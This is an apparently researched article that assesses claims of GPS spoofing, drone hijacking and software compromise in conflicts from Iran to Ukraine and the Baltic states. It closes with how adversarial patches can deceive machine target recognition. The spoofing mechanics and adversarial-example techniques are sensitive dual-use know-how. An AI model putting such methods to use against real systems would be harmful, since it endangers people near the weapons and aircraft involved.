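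Outside experts disagreed about the claim. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, told the Christian Science Monitor that diverting a drone this way was "certainly possible", though not easy. A Wired article excerpted in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) described the attack as not implausible, but far harder than Iran's boast suggested. Goldsmith doubted the whole story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011). Critics pointed out that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors. The engineer never explained how Iran had defeated the drone's GPS protection, saying only that it was no harder than an earlier hack of Google's security certificates.

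The public evidence is the aircraft itself. When it appeared on television, banners hid its undercarriage, which might have shown outsiders how it came down. The United States certainly lost the drone, and interference may well have diverted it. An intact airframe is more likely after a controlled landing than after a fall from high altitude. But a drone that has lost its link may also descend under its own autopilot, so the aircraft's condition can't show that Iran chose where it came down.

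### What the Texas trials demonstrated

Six months after the capture, Todd Humphreys's group at the University of Texas at Austin tested a weaker claim, that false satellite signals can make a drone move as someone else wishes. In June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, the group took a small university-owned helicopter drone to White Sands Missile Range, a military test site in New Mexico. From more than half a kilometre away, the researchers sent the hovering drone false signals indicating that it was climbing. Its autopilot responded by descending, and a safety pilot took manual control before it hit the ground. In a later paper, the group claimed only rudimentary control of the drone.

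A year later, with the captain's agreement, the group tried the same idea on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. From on board, the researchers gradually shifted the position that the ship's GPS reported. The yacht appeared to be leaving its planned track, so the crew corrected its course, and each correction took it further from that track. It ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres away, but the chart display showed it on the planned one and the navigation equipment raised no alarm.

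The yacht trial is the clearest public demonstration of steering, since the ship followed a course the researchers had chosen. The drone trial showed control over a direction of movement, but not over a destination. Both trials used civilian signals, and the researchers had the owner's permission and knew exactly where the target was. An enemy trying to steer a small drone over a long distance, at night and in the middle of an attack, would have none of these advantages. The trials therefore make Iran's account more believable in principle, but they do not show that Iran could have steered a military aircraft this way.

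The yacht and helicopter cases bear directly on weapons without crews. People made the corrections that took the yacht off course, but the helicopter's autopilot made its own, and only the safety pilot, who could see the aircraft, stopped its descent.

### Kyiv's false Peru

Ukraine makes claims on a much larger scale. Its Lima system, built by the Ukrainian company Cascade Systems, broadcasts false satellite signals during Russian attacks. Phones and cars in Kyiv then often show their location as Lima, Peru, more than 12,000 kilometres away, and sometimes as Belarus or Africa, according to Il Post's *Il sistema ucraino che fa credere a droni e missili russi* (2026). Taxi apps plot journeys between districts of Kyiv that cross Europe and South America. When New York Times reporters went to see the antennas in November 2026, the company's driver got lost because the navigation system showed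 the car in Peru. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026) reproduces the opening of their report.

These side effects are the best independent evidence about Lima, because anyone in the city with a phone can observe them. They confirm that it spoofs ordinary receivers over a wide area, but they don't show how many weapons it stops. The only public figures on that come from the manufacturer and Night Watch, the military unit that operates the system. Most of those in the table are taken from *Ukrainian electronic warfare system Lima has downed 26 Kinzhal missiles* (Hubina, 2026).

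| Russian weapon | Claimed result | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Kinzhal, a ballistic missile launched from aircraft | 26 brought down in the first quarter of 2026; 58 of 59 since the system began work against them | Cascade; Night Watch |
| Cruise missiles | 33 diverted in the first quarter of 2026 | Cascade |
| Drones | More than 10,000 diverted in the first quarter of 2026 | Cascade |
| Guided bombs | More than 98 per cent brought down in areas the system covers | Cascade |
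| Iskander, a ground-launched ballistic missile | Misses of 100 metres to over a kilometre, against about 10 metres before | Night Watch's commander |

The head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's ground forces has endorsed the Kinzhal figure, but he is not a neutral source, and Il Post notes that international media have not verified the results. RNTF, an American foundation that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, introduced the New York Times extract by noting that governments sometimes spread misinformation in wartime.

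The count of 58 out of 59 is also weak because it covers missiles launched at sites that Night Watch protects. When a missile lands in a field far from anything, Night Watch has to infer its target, and it also takes credit for the miss. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026) describes a Kinzhal that seemed to have got through on the night of 28 March. The official report left it unaccounted for until Night Watch found the crash site in an empty field and attributed the miss to Lima. Lima may have caused the miss, but so could a fault in the missile.

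Cascade also says that the air-defence network uses Lima to send weapons to the "safest possible zones", which would be steering into an area. The visible evidence gives little support for this. A position in Peru is so far off that a weapon able to check it against its own motion sensors should reject it, which would have much the same effect as jamming. Weapons may receive signals that phones do not. But most of Ukraine is open country, so most weapons that miss a city will come down somewhere fairly safe even if nobody steers them. To show steering, Cascade would have to show that weapons land in safe places more often than they would by chance.

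Lima probably diverts many weapons, but the number is unknown. Even if the Iskander figures are accurate, a missile diverted by a few hundred metres over a city may still hit another building.

### The incursions of 2026

The Baltic and Finnish cases involve Ukrainian drones, most of them on their way to ports and refineries in north-western Russia. On 23 March debris from one fell on a frozen lake in southern Lithuania, close to Belarus. Meduza's *Last week, Ukrainian drones reportedly landed in Latvia, Estonia, and Lithuania* reports that Lithuanian officials identified it as a Ukrainian drone meant for targets in Russia. A day or two later, during a large Ukrainian attack on the Leningrad region and the port of Ust-Luga, another drone exploded near Krāslava in south-eastern Latvia. A third hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in north-eastern Estonia but did no serious damage. Meduza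 dates the Auvere strike to 24 March, and Estonia's defence minister to 25 March.

Two more drones came down in southern Finland on 29 March, near the town of Kouvola. Finnish authorities identified one as Ukrainian but not the other, and Ukraine apologised. On 31 March two fell in Estonia, one into Lake Peipus on the Russian border and the other near the village of Hammaste.

On 7 May a drone struck the Latvian oil depot at Rēzekne, possibly in part because of its target-recognition software. Another drone was sighted in eastern Lithuania on 17 May. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. According to *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026), this was the first time an allied jet had downed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day a drone alert in Vilnius closed the airport and sent members of parliament to shelters.

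Estonia recorded a brief crossing on 18 July, and on 24 August people found drone wreckage near Aakre, in the south. The authorities do not know when that drone arrived. On 18 October a drone entered Lithuania from the direction of Poland, crossed several districts and crashed in the northern district of Pasvalys, damaging a moving car but not hurting the person inside. Ukraine apologised again, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026).

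The night of 10–11 November was the most complicated. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace while Ukraine was attacking north-western Russia and setting fire to the port area at Ust-Luga (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). One flew from Belarus into Latvia and continued north towards Russia. Another crossed all of Lithuania. Fighters tried twice to shoot it down and failed, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

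In the latest incident, on 27 November, a drone briefly entered eastern Latvia. Cole (2026), in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*, reported that Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, which returned without revealing where the intruding drone had come from or what had happened to it. Estonia sounded an alert in six counties the same morning.

Estonia's count is the most complete. Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2 December 2026) reports defence minister Martin Herem's count of 39 entries on 12 days. He said six drones had fallen on Estonian territory, although the article describes only five. Most entries lasted a few minutes. Herem compared them with the thousands of drones that Ukraine had sent against Russian targets near Estonia over the same period. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, fewer than 2 per cent entered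 Estonia.

### How far drift alone could take them

Suppose that a drone's heading is wrong by a small constant angle. Its distance from the planned line then grows steadily:

sideways error = distance flown × tan(heading error)

For an error of 1 degree over 1,000 kilometres, this gives 1,000 × 0.0175, or about 17 kilometres. The next table shows the constant error that would explain how far some of the drones strayed. Ukraine does not publish launch sites or routes, so the last two columns assume flights of two different lengths.

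| Where the drone ended up | Rough distance off course | Error needed over 1,000 km | Error needed over 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rēzekne, Latvia | At least 40 km | 2° | 5° |
| Auvere, Estonia | 45 km | 3° | 5° |
| Kouvola, Finland | 120 km | 7° | 13° |
| Utena district, Lithuania (17 May) | 200 km | 11° | 22° |
| Varėna district, Lithuania (23 March) | 350 km | 19° | 35° |

The Rēzekne figure is the distance to the Russian border, so the drone strayed at least that far. The figures for Auvere and Kouvola are distances from Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian ports that Ukraine attacked this spring. The Lithuanian figures come from *Lost or Redirected?*, the Latvian site BB.LV's version of an analysis by the BBC's Russian service. The BBC measured them from the point where Belarus meets Russia's Pskov region.

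An error of a few degrees is normal for a cheap compass, and wind adds to it. A drone that holds a compass heading without position fixes cannot reliably measure how far the wind is carrying it sideways. A crosswind of 5 metres per second moves it 18 kilometres every hour. Marek Kohv, of the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, told the BBC that the fallen drones were mostly of the Shahed type, which fly low and rather slowly. Such a drone needs more than five hours to cover 1,000 kilometres, long enough for that wind to push it 90 kilometres off course. Drift can therefore easily explain Auvere and Rēzekne, and can explain Kouvola if the weather contributed.

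None of this rules out Russian electronic warfare. A working satellite receiver would let the autopilot correct for a bad compass or a crosswind almost at once, so a drone that drifted this far had probably lost its position fixes, through either jamming or a fault. The geometry shows that nobody needed to steer these drones, but it can't distinguish a jammed receiver from a broken one.

The Lithuanian case is harder to explain. Lithuania borders Russia only at Kaliningrad, a Baltic exclave that Ukraine had not attacked when the BBC made its analysis. The drone that reached Varėna had flown much less than 1,000 kilometres if it came directly from Ukraine, so the larger angle in the table is more accurate. No ordinary compass error is that big. Either the drone flew a planned route across Belarus, much closer to Lithuania than the BBC assumed, or something changed its course.

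The drone that crossed Lithuania on 11 November turned at least once. According to Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026), it came from Belarus near Druskininkai, in the far south, may have crossed briefly into Poland, and then turned north through Marijampolė, Kaunas and Panevėžys. It left Lithuania near Pasvalys, crossed Latvia and entered Estonia near Krabi. A constant heading error produces a straight line, so drift alone can't explain this flight. Herem said the flight had no confirmed explanation.

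After the turn, the drone flew north and then north-east, broadly towards the Russian coast that Ukraine was attacking that night. Interference may have pushed it far to the west over Belarus before it recovered its true position and headed for its target again across three NATO countries, without anyone aiming it at them. A route that its operators programmed by mistake could look the same, as could one that Ukraine planned on purpose. But Ukraine denies using Baltic airspace, and Herem said that the surviving parts of drones found in Estonia had provided no evidence against Ukraine's account.

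The October drone had also come from the direction of Poland, and it crashed in the same district where the November drone left the country. Random errors rarely repeat so closely. Two flights are too few to prove a common cause, but they suggest one, such as the same false signal or the same planned route.

### The Kaliningrad antennas

One possible source of that signal, according to Lithuania, is Russia's spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad. Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said in May that Russia had increased their number from three in early 2025 to 36, and that they could falsify GPS up to 450 kilometres away. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) reports that he did not explain how the range was measured. The Russian embassy in Vilnius did not immediately comment, but Moscow has frequently denied accusations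 of electronic interference and calls them a Western smear.

A range of 450 kilometres is plausible for airliners but not for drones near the ground. Satellite navigation uses frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a distant transmitter from a low receiver. With heights in metres, the greatest distance in kilometres is roughly

4.1 × (√transmitter height + √receiver height)

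For an antenna 100 metres above its surroundings and an airliner at 10,000 metres, this comes to about 450 kilometres, the same as the Lithuanian figure. For a drone at 100 metres, it is only about 80 kilometres. Auvere is more than 500 kilometres from Kaliningrad and Rēzekne more than 300, so transmitters in Kaliningrad are very unlikely to have diverted the low-flying drones that reached either place. BB.LV notes that Russia has other electronic warfare units closer to the drones' usual route. Those units are more likely to have diverted them.

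Marijampolė is about 40 kilometres from Kaliningrad, well within reach of the antennas there, so they could have affected the November drone as it turned north. They do not easily explain why it was already so far west.

Kuliesius also said that the interference increases sharply during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia. In Klaipėda, on the Lithuanian coast, online bus timetables stop working at those times because they depend on GPS. This pattern is good evidence that Russia uses the transmitters against drones. We would expect it from a country defending itself, but it would look the same if Russia also wanted the drones to land in Lithuania.

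### Did anyone choose where they went?

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, made the strongest public case for steering. He said on 31 March that intelligence confirmed "deliberate and targeted actions by Russia" in all the incidents so far (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says*). He suggested that Russia wanted to turn Ukraine's allies against Ukraine, which is a credible motive. But Ukraine has not published the intelligence, and it has an obvious interest in blaming Russia for damage its own weapons do to friendly countries.

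Ukraine's statements have also varied. Just before Sybiha spoke, the foreign ministry's spokesman had said that the drones in Finland had most likely ended up there because Russian electronic warfare disrupted their navigation. After the October crash, the ministry said only that Russian systems "may" have redirected the drone. This caution suggests that Ukraine may not have had firm proof of steering in every case in March.

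Lithuania also says that Russia uses spoofing to steer Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace, according to Livingstone. However, the Lithuanian regulator gave details only of the number and range of the transmitters. These details show that Russia can deceive receivers in the region, but they are not evidence that it chose where any drone would go.

Kohv doubts that it did. He told the BBC that Russia mainly jams GPS, that spoofing or taking control of a drone is more complicated, and that there is very little time to do it. He also pointed out that some of the drones had landed in random places. Lakes, a field and a village are odd places for an adversary to steer a drone. *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, reaches the same conclusion. It calls claims of systematic takeover and redirection "likely exaggerated"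 and describes navigation errors from disruption as more plausible in most cases. The foundation strongly supports Ukraine and harshly criticises Russian propaganda, so it had no political reason to play down the accusation.

The scattered crash sites are strong evidence against steering to chosen points, but much weaker evidence against steering into an area, because an adversary who wanted only to embarrass Ukraine would not care where in Estonia a drone landed. The behaviour of the drones that did not crash is more informative. Most of those over Estonia left within minutes, and one of the November drones passed through Latvia and continued towards Russia. If Russia was trying to drop Ukrainian drones on its neighbours, its method was very inefficient and risked sending some of them back towards its own ports.

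Uneven reporting also distorts the picture. Drones that stray west into Estonia set off alerts and make the news, but those that stray east and fall in Russian forests leave no public record. The known strays would therefore all be in NATO countries even if as many had gone east. BB.LV makes this point and adds that Russia's own drones have repeatedly entered Poland, Moldova and Romania, where one hit a block of flats on 29 May and injured two people. Some of those flights may have been deliberate, but they suggest that both sides' long-range drones often go astray in this war.

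The BBC's analysis found no definitive evidence for any one explanation. It cites a Telegraph article of 22 May that linked the stray drones to a powerful transmitter in the Kaliningrad region, but notes that the article lacked a full set of technical evidence, such as signal recordings, flight paths or debris studies. It adds that many of the long-range drones need no link to an operator, so an adversary could not have seized them through one. On the evidence so far, Russian interference probably diverted many of the drones that reached Estonia, Latvia and Finland, though a fault or a planning error could explain any single one. Deliberate steering into an area remains possible, mainly because of the Lithuanian flights, but steering to a chosen point looks unlikely because the crash sites are so scattered.

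Lithuania could probably settle part of the question. Its regulator has counted 36 antennas, so it can presumably also record the false positions they broadcast. Comparing those positions with the radar tracks of 18 October and 11 November would show whether a drone that accepted them would have followed those tracks.

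## Taking over a weapon through its command link or software

A weapon accepts an order if it arrives in the right format and, on better-protected systems, carries cryptographic proof that the sender holds the right key. The weapon has no other way to identify its owner, so anyone who can meet those conditions can control it as the owner would, and it will still work as designed.

A takeover is harder to detect from on board than a deceived sensor. A false satellite position may disagree with the motion sensors, but after a takeover all the sensor readings are correct, so comparing them doesn't reveal that the orders come from an adversary. The adversary can also replace the target stored in the drone's memory, whereas someone who only falsifies the drone's position has to work around that target.

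An intruder may gain control of only some of a weapon's functions. Someone who can steer a remotely piloted drone can't necessarily fire its missiles, because designers can require separate authorisation for that. The same precaution may do less to protect an autonomous weapon. An intruder who can only move its search area may not need to do anything else, since the weapon will attack any matching target it finds there. This is an inference from how such weapons work, and no one has recorded a case of it.

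### Reading, disrupting and commanding

News reports use "hacking" for three different outcomes: an adversary reads a drone's data, such as its video or files; disrupts its link, so that its operators lose contact; or commands the drone. Only the third is a takeover. Success at one is poor evidence of success at another, because a drone's video and the orders sent to it can travel separately, with different protection.

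| Case | What the evidence shows | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Video from American drones in Iraq, reported in 2009 | Reading | US defence officials |
| Malware at an American drone base, 2011 | None of the three | US Air Force |
| Counter-drone products | Commanding small commercial drones | Manufacturers and, for some models, independent researchers |
| Servers for Russian drone software, 2025 | Disrupting the supply of software, not drones in flight | The software's developers |
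| Russian targeting application, June 2026 | Reading | Ukrainian press |
| Ukrainian copter, July 2026 | Reading | A Russian war correspondent |
| Quantum Systems, a German drone maker, October 2026 | Malicious software on customers' servers, but not in drones | The company and the German press |

### Video from American drones

In December 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used $26 software to intercept live video from American Predator drones. Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009) reproduces the opening of the story, which attributed the interception to an unprotected communications link.

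Despite that headline, a senior defence official said there was no evidence that the militants had jammed the drones' signals or taken control of the aircraft, according to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*. Dale Meyerrose, a former intelligence official who had helped introduce the drones in the 1990s, compared the militants to criminals listening to police scanners. He said they had done "no hacking" and had only intercepted a broadcast.

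The Pentagon's denial is believable, even though it had an interest in playing the story down. Receiving an unencrypted broadcast does not let anyone send commands to the aircraft, and a group that had seized a Predator would have had strong reason to publicize it.

Intercepting the video was still useful to the militants, who could learn which buildings and roads the Americans were watching. American forces found the first recordings on a captured militant's laptop in December 2008 and more on other laptops the following July. They had known about the weakness for over a decade but assumed that adversaries could not exploit it. By the time they began encrypting the video, they had at least 600 aircraft and thousands of ground stations to upgrade.

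### Malware at Creech

In October 2011 Wired magazine reported that a virus had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, one of the bases from which American crews fly armed drones overseas. The Los Angeles Times' *Combat drones’ computer systems reportedly infected with virus* (2011) summarised the article, which relied on unnamed sources. The sources said the virus was a keylogger, a program that records what people type, and had survived several attempts to remove it. Military specialists did not know how far it had spread or whether anyone had introduced it deliberately.

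The Air Force disputed much of this within days. In a statement carried by Dark Reading's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011), it described the virus as a common program for stealing passwords, "more of a nuisance than an operational threat". The Air Force said the virus was on portable hard drives and a stand-alone mission-support network, separate from the system pilots used to fly the aircraft. General Robert Kehler, then head of US Strategic Command, thought the virus had probably got in when someone changed a hard drive by hand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*.

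Accounts conflict on who knew about the infection. The Air Force said that its network defenders had found the malware on 15 September and then told the base. But in a follow-up article published by Brookings, a Washington research institution, a source involved in Air Force network operations said that nobody had told them about the infection before the press did. Two weeks after the official denial, F. E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator Drone Virus* (2011) repeated that the virus had logged pilots' every keystroke. The page directs readers to Wired's article and adds no evidence of its own, so it does not independently confirm the claim, even though it comes from inside the service.

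In either version, nobody showed that an outsider had read a drone's data, disrupted a drone or commanded one. But the Air Force's own account shows that malicious software can reach a stand-alone military network on a portable drive. This matters for weapons that supposedly can't be hacked because nothing connects to them.

### Small commercial drones

Companies already sell systems that can take control of someone else's drone, but only if it is a small commercial one. Some of these systems, including those from the Israeli firm D-Fend Solutions, land the intruding drone at a place the defender has chosen. Companies market this as safer than shooting the drone down, because a controlled landing is less likely to hurt anyone.

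Information on how well these products work comes mainly from their manufacturers, and independent figures on their failures are hard to find. But Jonathan Andersson, a security researcher at Trend Micro, showed in 2016 that such takeovers are possible. He demonstrated a device that took over hobby drones in flight and locked out their pilots.

Best, Schmid and colleagues (2020) also found, in the RAND Corporation study *How to Analyze the Cyber Threat from Drones*, that commercial drones are highly vulnerable to cyberattack, and they named the drones' controllers and control signals as points of access. In one of their example attacks, the attacker reads and deletes a drone's files in mid-flight without changing its course. They were particularly concerned about attacks that operators would not notice. If American border officers used drones to scan cargo, for instance, a compromised drone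 could report a dangerous load as safe.

A product that can take control of a popular quadcopter may be useless against a military drone with a custom encrypted link. But both armies in Ukraine have dropped grenades from ordinary quadcopters, and anyone who took over one of those would have an armed drone. The products are advertised as a way to land a drone safely, though, and a controlled landing is not evidence that anyone has used a captured drone to attack.

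### Software and suppliers in the Ukraine war

Telyashev (2026) reported in *Боец РФ внедрился в систему украинского БПЛА в режиме реального времени*, for the Russian state outlet Vesti, that a Russian soldier had penetrated a Ukrainian drone's system in real time. The evidence was an anecdote from Alexander Sladkov, a war correspondent attached to a Russian brigade. He described the soldier as an "invisible virtual passenger" who saw everything through the copter's camera, and said that Russian forces were already using the method widely. If the story is true, the soldier watched the drone's video, as the militants in Iraq had done, but neither Sladkov nor Telyashev described him giving the drone an order.

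According to a Ukrainian report, *Хакери зламали російський застосунок для наведення цілей та управління військами* (Kostenko, 2026), hackers broke into Glaz/Groza, a Russian application for targeting and directing troops, and gained access to its data. The report describes only access to data; changing the targets would be far more serious.

Attackers also target software suppliers. In July 2025 the Russian developers of modified software for commercial drones said that hackers had disabled the servers that distributed it but had not damaged the software itself.

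The most serious known case came in the autumn of 2026. Quantum Systems, a Bavarian manufacturer, supplies Vector reconnaissance drones to Ukraine and to the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026), citing Der Spiegel, reported that intruders had entered the company's networks and planted malicious code disguised as an update to the drones' flight-planning software. The false update spread to servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers, where an inspection found it, but it did not reach the drones.

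The company said that it had detected the attack in late October and contained the threat, and that the people using its drones had been at no risk. The Bundeswehr nevertheless stopped flying all of the firm's drones (Euronews, *Bundeswehr besorgt nach Cyberangriff auf deutsche Drohnenfirma Quantum*, 2026). Quantum Systems would not discuss particular customers but said that its fleets remained operational (Li, *德国无人机制造商遭网络攻击*, Xinhua, 2026). Both reports can be true, since an owner may ground drones that still work.

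Quantum Systems blamed "hostile actors" without naming them. The authorities had not identified the attackers when Kommersant published *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026) on 13 November. The German news agency dpa reported in *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum* that a prosecutor general had opened an investigation.

There is no public account of what the code would have done. Attackers could use flight-planning software to steal routes or to change them, so the choice of target alone does not show that they wanted to control the drones. The known damage was the grounding of the fleet, which was a sensible decision by the Bundeswehr. Vignard predicted in 2017 that armed forces might ground a whole class of weapons if an adversary turned one of them against civilians or friendly forces. The Bundeswehr grounded its fleet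 after a less serious attack, in which the false update never reached a drone.

### The argument that no link means no takeover

Some people see these risks as a reason to make weapons more autonomous. Vignard notes a version of this argument about jamming, which is that an arsenal that does not need communications is more resilient when an enemy can cut them. The same reasoning applies to takeover, because an adversary cannot seize a weapon in flight through its link if the weapon accepts no orders after launch.

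That is correct, and removing the radio link would defeat the counter-drone products that take control by radio. A fibre-optic cable can also replace the radio link, leaving the operator in control with no radio signal to jam. Drones that trail such a cable now make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The cable limits how far the drone can go, so it does not suit long-range weapons.

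The no-link argument covers only the time after launch. Before launch, people build the weapon, install and update its software, and load its mission, and an adversary or a disloyal insider could interfere at any of these steps. An autonomous weapon also gets more of its instructions before launch than a piloted one does. If an intruder alters the target in a piloted drone's mission file, the pilot may notice on the screen that the drone is approaching a hospital, whereas an autonomous weapon would carry out the altered mission.

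Vignard writes that armed forces often add military security to civilian technology only after buying it, so some components may lack protection. An adversary can tamper with the examples engineers use to train a weapon's software, or with the data it receives later. Malicious code can also lie dormant in a weapon and act without warning. Vignard cites Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, as proof that code can damage or take control of physical machinery. She also cites a 2014 Pentagon review that found significant weaknesses in nearly every American weapon system it tested.

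Before launch, defenders have time to inspect the software. The Bundeswehr's inspectors found the false update on a server, and nobody could have made the same check on a drone halfway to its target. But inspections miss some flaws, and Vignard quotes a 2016 estimate that finding and fixing a software flaw took ten months on average. A weapon that waits at sea or in the air for weeks may still be operating long after its last inspection. If its owners then learn of a flaw, they need a link to repair the software remotely, recall the weapon or shut it down.

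Interference before launch may also affect many weapons at once. Suppose that an army has 100 identical drones, and that an enemy who attacks their links one by one has a 5 per cent chance of seizing each. The expected loss is

100 × 0.05 = 5 drones

If the attempts are independent, the chance of losing 20 or more is below one in a million. If the drones instead have no links, but the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of slipping malicious code into an update that all of them receive, the expected loss is still five drones. However, the chance of losing all 100 rises from almost zero to 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent chance of losing none. These percentages are invented, and a well-guarded update system might be far safer than a radio link. Vignard describes the choice between uniform and varied software as a balance, since varied software limits how far one flaw can spread but makes it harder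 for weapons to work together.

Some long-range weapons are keeping their links. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russian attack drones over Kyiv that carry cameras and form mesh networks, in which each drone passes messages on to its neighbours. Such networks let Russian operators control drones up to 175 kilometres away, according to Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026). Weapons that coordinate with one another would need similar links even without a human operator. Each drone would accept information from the others, which would give an intruder another possible way in. Best and colleagues expected networked swarms to widen the range of possible attacks.

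### Has an enemy ever made an armed drone strike?

No public case appears to show an enemy taking command of an armed military drone and making it attack. News stories such as Telyashev's describe watching, although their headlines suggest control. The RQ-170 that Iran captured was unarmed and, even by Iran's account, received false positions rather than orders. Lithuania's accusation, reported by Livingstone, that Russia steers Ukrainian drones also concerns spoofing.

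News reports are weak evidence of whether such a strike has happened, because both sides might hide it. The attackers would want to keep using their access, and the owners would not want to admit that they had lost control. If the drone hit its own side, investigators might well blame a pilot's mistake or a software fault. But Russia and Ukraine both publicise their successes in electronic warfare, including some doubtful ones, and turning an enemy's armed drone against its own troops would be an exceptional propaganda victory. So it has probably happened rarely, if at all.

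## Deceiving target recognition

An adversary who cannot access a weapon's communications link or software may still be able to change what its camera records. Armies have long hidden and faked targets to deceive human observers. Recognition software can also fail in ways that people do not, and researchers have studied those failures for more than a decade. But most of their evidence comes from laboratories, and several of the best-known effects have weakened or disappeared in outdoor tests.

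### Why small changes can alter the answer

A recogniser turns an image *x*, which is a grid of numbers, into an answer *f(x)*, such as "truck". In the textbook definition, an adversarial example is an altered image *x* + δ that meets two conditions:

*f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *f*(*x*), and no number in δ is larger than a limit ε

The limit is usually so small that a person sees no difference between the two images. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) uses a broader definition that covers any input an adversary crafts to make a trained model reliably behave wrongly, including printed patterns that anyone can see.

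Invisible changes can matter because there are so many of them. A colour image of 640 by 480 points contains 921,600 numbers. Suppose that shifting any one of them by a single step of brightness moves the score for "truck" up or down by 0.00001. Random shifts mostly cancel out, so their combined effect is typically about

√921,600 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01

If every shift goes in the direction that lowers the score, they add up instead:

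921,600 × 0.00001 ≈ 9.2

Ordinary camera noise resembles the random case, so recognisers usually work despite it. The figures are invented, and a real network is more complicated than a simple sum, though it behaves roughly like one when the changes are tiny. An attacker needs knowledge of the network to work out whether to raise or lower each number. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker has a full copy of the network, and black-box if the attacker can only observe its outputs or has to guess how it works.

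### Hiding, relabelling and inventing targets

An attacker may want to hide a target from the software, make one object look like another, or create a false target, as a decoy does. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) cites experiments in which slightly altered images led neural networks to label a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle. A weapon that made the first error would leave the bus alone, while one that made the second might attack something harmless.

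These aims are not equally difficult. A camera on an approaching drone supplies many frames a second, and a hidden target has to stay hidden in nearly all of them. Suppose that a pattern hides a tank in 90 per cent of frames and that each frame is independent of the others. The chance that the tank stays hidden for 30 frames is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

A pattern that creates a false tank in only 10 per cent of frames has a much better chance of doing so at least once:

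1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

Successive frames look alike, so the gap is smaller in practice, and designers can require a detection to last for several frames before the weapon acts on it. But hiding a target in most frames may not protect it, and a false detection in a few frames may be enough to make a badly designed weapon fire.

### Vehicles seen from above

The first adversarial examples slightly changed every pixel of an image, which nobody can do to a real scene. Researchers therefore turned to patches, which can be printed and which change only a limited area, but as strongly as the attacker likes. A patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen, which makes it much less effective.

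*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this with simulated decals on vehicle roofs. The main target was software that marks which points of an aerial image belong to a vehicle, and the decals were designed with full knowledge of that software. Decals tailored to individual images succeeded in all 24 images of a test set. A single printable decal used on every vehicle succeeded in 10 of the 24, and in 12.7 per cent of a much larger set that included slanting views. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded in 8.2 per cent of the larger set, so much of the decal's effect may have come from covering part of the roof.

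The decal's success depended heavily on the height and angle from which it was photographed. From almost directly above, it succeeded in 69 per cent of images taken from 19 to 30 metres, but in under 4 per cent of those taken from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded at more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

The researchers then printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances chosen to match the simulated heights. The decal failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs. If its true success rate were 13.3 per cent, the chance of 21 failures in a row would be (1 − 0.133)²¹, or about 5 per cent. The test is therefore evidence against rates above about 13 per cent, but it cannot rule out the 12 per cent that Shrestha and colleagues expected from simulation.

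Even that limit may be too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses. If photographs from the same pose tend to succeed or fail together, there were in effect seven trials, and the limit rises to about 35 per cent. The test also used an object detector, a type of software that the decal had barely affected even in simulation. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how printing affects a pattern.

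A test with a full-sized vehicle is more informative. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, filmed a Jeep in the Californian desert in 22 drone videos, mostly from about 120 metres up. Their patches worked well on a computer, where one cut a detector's average precision (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it unchanged. The team then fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route, but found no frame in which the patches worked as intended.

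The printed patches still produced false detections in close-up phone photographs, so printing had not ruined them. The researchers suspected the change of scale. In one digital example, shrinking a patch by about a tenth cancelled its effect. But they had a small budget and had prepared only one of their eight patches for changes of size, so a better-funded attacker might do better. The software also made mistakes of its own, labelling the Jeep a haul truck and, at close range, a building.

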